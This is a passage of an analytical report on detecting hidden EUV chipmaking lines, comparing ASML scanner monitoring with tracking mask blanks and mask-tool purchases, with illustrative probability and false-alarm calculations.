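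US officials showed no evidence in public. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, writes that the Commerce Department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked for proof, and that other officials called the information too sensitive to share. Those officials said they had signs that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the scanners. ASML denied this too. US officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

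ASML's main evidence was its own count of 314 scanners in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. Tom's Hardware reports that the one EUV scanner the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands. ASML is the company under suspicion, so it has an interest in what the count shows. But *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that a scanner had slipped into China, because it has to be flown in on cargo planes, installed, calibrated and regularly serviced.

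An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence pointed out that a scanner in China would also need other restricted tools. ASML (2025) had told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that nobody can make chips with an ASML machine alone, because a factory needs machines from several suppliers in countries such as the United States and Japan.

Mask suppliers could therefore have helped to test the accusation. If Hoya, AGC and Lasertec had opened their sales records, an investigator could have looked for Chinese orders that made sense only with a working scanner. The evidence would have come from companies that nobody was accusing, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

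The dispute soon reached the Dutch parliament, where Hoogeveen (2026) asked on 23 June, in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, whether the United States had given the Netherlands any concrete information or proof. A foreign ministry memo of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours and advised the trade minister to approve the answers that Sjoerdsma (2026) sent to parliament a week later.

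By early December the public evidence was much the same. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview that the company knew where every EUV machine was and how it was running, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

The political argument had shifted to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls on chipmaking equipment. In late November Congress was considering attaching it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch government was trying to stop it, according to 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机：出口老一代的，中国就不加速创新* (2026).

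Fouquet argued in the same interview that cutting a country off completely makes it work two or three times as hard on its own technology. His company sells machines to China, so he has an interest in making this argument. But if he is right, stricter controls would also give China more reason to make its own mask blanks, and foreign sales records would then be less useful as evidence.

On the public evidence, ASML's account is more believable than the accusation. But ASML's account covers only scanners the company made, and China has reportedly built one of its own.

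### What ASML can see

ASML's scanners send data to the company continuously. According to an internal presentation that Tom's Hardware describes, ASML can detect interruptions, unusual activity and lost connections. Customers can't take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help.

A factory could unplug the connection. ASML would notice the change but not know the cause, which might be a network fault. An engineer's visit would usually identify the cause, and inspectors could also check the machines. Checking all 340 within a year would take fewer than one visit a day.

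The 26 retired machines need a different check, since a switched-off scanner presumably sends no data. Someone has to confirm that each machine's owner destroyed it, or find out where its parts went. The parts matter because the team behind the Chinese prototype reportedly salvaged some from older machines.

ASML can't monitor know-how in the same way. Gore-Langton mentions a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen company secrets. Stolen designs and experienced engineers can help someone build a scanner even if all 340 ASML machines stay where they are.

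The count of scanners is still much more accurate than any available count of blanks. One missing machine would be only 0.3% of ASML's total, but the company would notice because it knows the exact number. Nobody outside the industry knows the world total of EUV blanks to within several thousand.

### Size, power, servicing and transport

| | ASML scanner | Mask writer or actinic tool | Blanks for one AI chip, first year |
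|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 180 tonnes | Several tonnes or more | About 31 kg |
| Power | About 1 megawatt | Tens of kilowatts or more | None |
| Servicing | Frequent, by ASML | Regular, usually by the maker | None |
| Transport | Several aircraft | Trucks or one aircraft | A few boxes |
| Location | Wafer factory | Usually a mask shop, in any country | Anywhere clean and dry |

The power figures and the weight of the mask tools are rough estimates. An EUV scanner uses so much power mainly because its laser turns little of the electricity it draws into EUV light. A mask writer's beams carry almost no power. In NuFlare's first multi-beam writer they carry 0.025 watts (500 nanoamps at 50,000 volts), so nearly all the electricity goes to pumps, computers and cooling.

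The scanner's size is most useful as evidence while someone is moving it. Once it is running, its power use is hard to distinguish from the rest of the factory's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A scanner uses about 1 megawatt. The factory around it uses more, but so does an ordinary DUV factory, and the two would look much alike in satellite images.

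The parts of a home-built scanner could arrive separately from domestic workshops over several years, so there would be no 180-tonne delivery to notice.

Masks involve more places and people. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret site has a 10% chance of exposure each year, through a talkative employee or a suspicious delivery. A wafer factory alone would have a 41% chance of exposure within five years. If the owner also ran a separate mask shop and blank plant, the chance of losing at least one of the three sites would be 79%:

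1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

Putting everything in one building would reduce the number of sites, but not the number of people who knew. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the experts a secret programme would need, and estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture. The number who can make a clean EUV blank must be much smaller. The departure of several of them from Hoya or S&S Tech to an obscure optics institute could reveal more than a shipment of glass.

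### How much a second kind of evidence adds

Suppose that scanner monitoring catches half of all hidden lines and that mask monitoring also catches half. Used together, they catch:

share caught = share found through the scanner + share missed × share of the missed that masks reveal

If the two are independent, mask monitoring also catches half of the lines that scanner monitoring misses:

50% + 50% × 50% = 75%

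If mask monitoring catches only a tenth of the missed lines, the total is much lower:

50% + 50% × 10% = 55%

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. In both examples, mask monitoring catches half of all hidden lines. In the second, out of 100 lines, it catches 45 of the 50 that scanner monitoring has already found, but only 5 of the other 50. So a good record on lines already found would be weak evidence that mask monitoring finds the ones scanner monitoring misses.

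The two methods can overlap even if they share no equipment, staff or records, because some owners are better at hiding things. Suppose half of the owners are careless and each method catches 90% of them, while the other half are careful and each method catches 10%. Each method alone catches half of all owners. Together they catch 59%, made up of 99% of the careless owners and 19% of the careful ones. A treaty body would worry most about careful owners backed by a government, and in this example the two methods together still miss most careful owners.

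Other causes would increase the overlap. One smuggling network might bring in both the scanner parts and the blanks, or a government might keep inspectors away from both the factory and the mask shop. Monitoring agencies could also add to the overlap if they relied on a single intelligence service for leads for both methods.

Hiding the scanner can occasionally make the masks easier to find. An owner who can't call ASML for service might run a dirtier machine and use up masks faster. An owner who keeps the line away from established mask shops may have to buy a mask writer and inspection tools for a new site.

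### A diverted scanner

A diverted ASML scanner uses standard masks, so an owner in a country without declared scanners may have to buy blanks or finished masks abroad. Suppose investigators have a 20% chance of noticing each year's order. Over five years they would have a 67% chance of noticing at least one:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the owner bought five years' supply in one order, and that order was only as visible as a smaller one, the chance would fall back to 20%. An owner who had smuggled in 180 tonnes of machinery would probably find it easy to smuggle in a few boxes of plates.

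Spare parts are another continuing source of evidence, because an ASML scanner needs support after it is bought. If the owner rarely changed the chip design, they might need ASML parts many times before they needed another mask blank, so investigators should watch the parts as closely as the masks.

The overlap is different if a declared chipmaker hides one scanner among many. It might report both the scanner and the blanks for it as scrapped, and an inspector who trusted the company's records would probably miss both. Inspectors who opened the boxes of scrapped plates might find the masks even if they had believed the scanner was scrapped.

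Baker considers undeclared machines inside declared factories and suggests monitoring the entrances for incoming machines or components. That could work for a scanner, which arrives in large crates, but not for masks.

### A home-built scanner

Mask evidence may be most valuable for detecting a domestically built scanner, because ASML's records are no help there. But an owner that builds its own scanner is also the most likely to make mask blanks domestically.

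Suppose, again for illustration, that scanner monitoring catches only 10% of home-built scanners, perhaps by detecting purchases of lasers or optics. Suppose also that mask monitoring catches 40% of builders who still buy blanks abroad and 5% of those who make their own, while scanner monitoring catches 10% of each group.

| Share of builders who buy blanks abroad | Caught through the scanner | Added by mask monitoring | Total |
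|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 21% |

In both rows, mask monitoring adds more than scanner monitoring finds. It works badly in the second row, but it can still be worthwhile there because scanner monitoring works even worse. The two rows could also describe one country at different times, as its programme replaces foreign blanks with its own.

Investigators have reason to collect supplier records early, because builders need plates to test a light source, a mirror or a complete prototype before they have a reliable blank of their own. An old order for a dozen blanks could help identify a programme that no longer buys any.

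A builder with a domestic source of mask blanks might still import some materials and parts. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking materials and parts through the chip supply chain as moderately feasible, but doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The same doubt applies to most EUV materials, although a polished plate of low-expansion glass in the standard mask size is fairly distinctive.

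### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a country has no declared EUV scanners but has 200 organisations that might buy mask equipment or materials, including universities, toolmakers and DUV mask shops. One of them runs a hidden EUV line. For each purchase below, assume the hidden line has a 50% chance of visibly making it within a year. The chance that one of the other organisations makes it is invented, but is higher for items with more innocent uses.

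| Purchase | Chance for each innocent organisation | Expected false alarms | Chance that a given alarm is the hidden line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mask writer | 20% | 40 | 1% |
| 30 EUV blanks | 2% | 4 | 11% |
| 100 EUV blanks | 0.1% | 0.2 | 71% |

The calculation for 30 blanks uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common hidden lines are with how often each kind of buyer would produce the evidence:

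0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 199 × 0.02) ≈ 11%

DUV mask shops also buy advanced writers, so these purchases raise many alarms and provide little information. An 11% chance is enough to justify a visit but not an accusation. Checking the buyer would be fairly easy, because a laboratory that ordered 30 blanks for research should be able to show the plates and what it did with them. Inspectors would expect to make four or five such visits a year, compared with about 40 if they followed up every writer purchase.

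The example assumes that a hidden line exists. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the country had one, the probability for an order of 30 blanks would fall from 11% to about 1%, and for an order of 100 from 71% to 20%. Even the larger order would then probably have an innocent explanation, but a 20% chance would still be too high to ignore.

The owner could also split the purchases. Ten laboratories ordering ten blanks each would look like ordinary research unless someone compared the orders, which is one reason to keep all the sellers' records together. Even then, the records would reveal only who bought the blanks, not where the blanks were. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar problem with AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific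 buildings.

Two suspicious purchases are stronger evidence than one, but it is easy to exaggerate how much stronger. In the example, a hidden line is 25 times as likely as an innocent organisation to order 30 blanks. Suppose the same buyer also orders an actinic inspection tool, which, taken on its own, a hidden line is 50 times as likely to do. Multiplying the two ratios raises the chance that the buyer runs the hidden line to 86%.

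That multiplication is wrong if innocent buyers also tend to order both together, as a laboratory starting research on EUV masks would. If, once we know about the blanks, a hidden line is only five times as likely as an innocent buyer to order the tool, the chance of a hidden line is 39%. Independence therefore matters for false alarms as well as for missed cases. An unexplained purchase of ASML spare parts would add more evidence, because a mask laboratory has no scanner to repair.

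### What does an absence of purchases prove?

An absence of mask purchases is evidence against a hidden line only to the extent that monitors would have noticed the purchases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden line, and for simplicity that nobody else there buys EUV blanks. After a year with no purchases seen, the chance becomes:

0.1 × chance of missing the line ÷ (0.1 × chance of missing the line + 0.9)

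If monitors would have missed half of such lines, the chance falls from 10% to about 5%. If they would have missed only a tenth, it falls to about 1%. If they would have missed 95% and the country can make its own blanks, it falls only to 9.5%.

More years without detected purchases don't necessarily add evidence. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of noticing an undeclared line each year, three years without a detection would reduce the probability that one exists from 10% to 1.4%. But if the owner had already bought enough blanks for a decade, the second and third years would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at about 5%, where it was after the first year.

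Some hidden scanners wouldn't need masks. If China had obtained an ASML scanner to take it apart and copy it, the machine might never have exposed a wafer. Hoya could then truthfully report no sales to China even if the accusation against ASML were true. Mask evidence can help detect *use* of a scanner, but verifying a treaty that bans possession requires evidence about the machine.

Sometimes a halt in purchases matters more than the purchases themselves. If an institute bought 20 EUV blanks a year and then bought none, it might have ended its research, found a middleman or learned to make its own. An inspector could check whether the institute was still using its mask writer and inspection tools. If it was, the inspector would have good reason to ask where the blanks were coming from.

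### Which is harder to hide?

The best argument that masks are harder to hide than the scanner is that the scanner's owner has to hide mask work repeatedly. The owner has to get blanks, write and inspect them, and replace them, and each new chip design requires much of this work again. Foreign suppliers may keep records that the owner can't delete, and few of the items have a convincing use in a country without EUV scanners, so one careless order for blanks could expose a scanner built in secret. Scher and colleagues consider the AI chip supply chain as a whole relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, with China's emerging domestic chain as a caveat.

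This argument is strong when the scanner's owner is isolated, depends on foreign masks and often changes designs, but weak when the owner is a large chipmaker with declared scanners or a state that makes its own blanks.

The counterargument is that masks are easier to hide than the scanner. A mask has no transmitter, needs no engineer and fits in a backpack. An owner can make masks in another country, store them for years or borrow them from a legitimate production line. An ASML scanner sends data to its maker, and moving one takes specialists and several aircraft. Even a home-built scanner has to stay somewhere with enough power, cooling and clean space to run.

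A diverted ASML scanner is therefore usually harder to hide than its masks. If the scanner is home-built, buying masks abroad may be easier to detect than the machine itself, but only until the builder no longer needs foreign masks.
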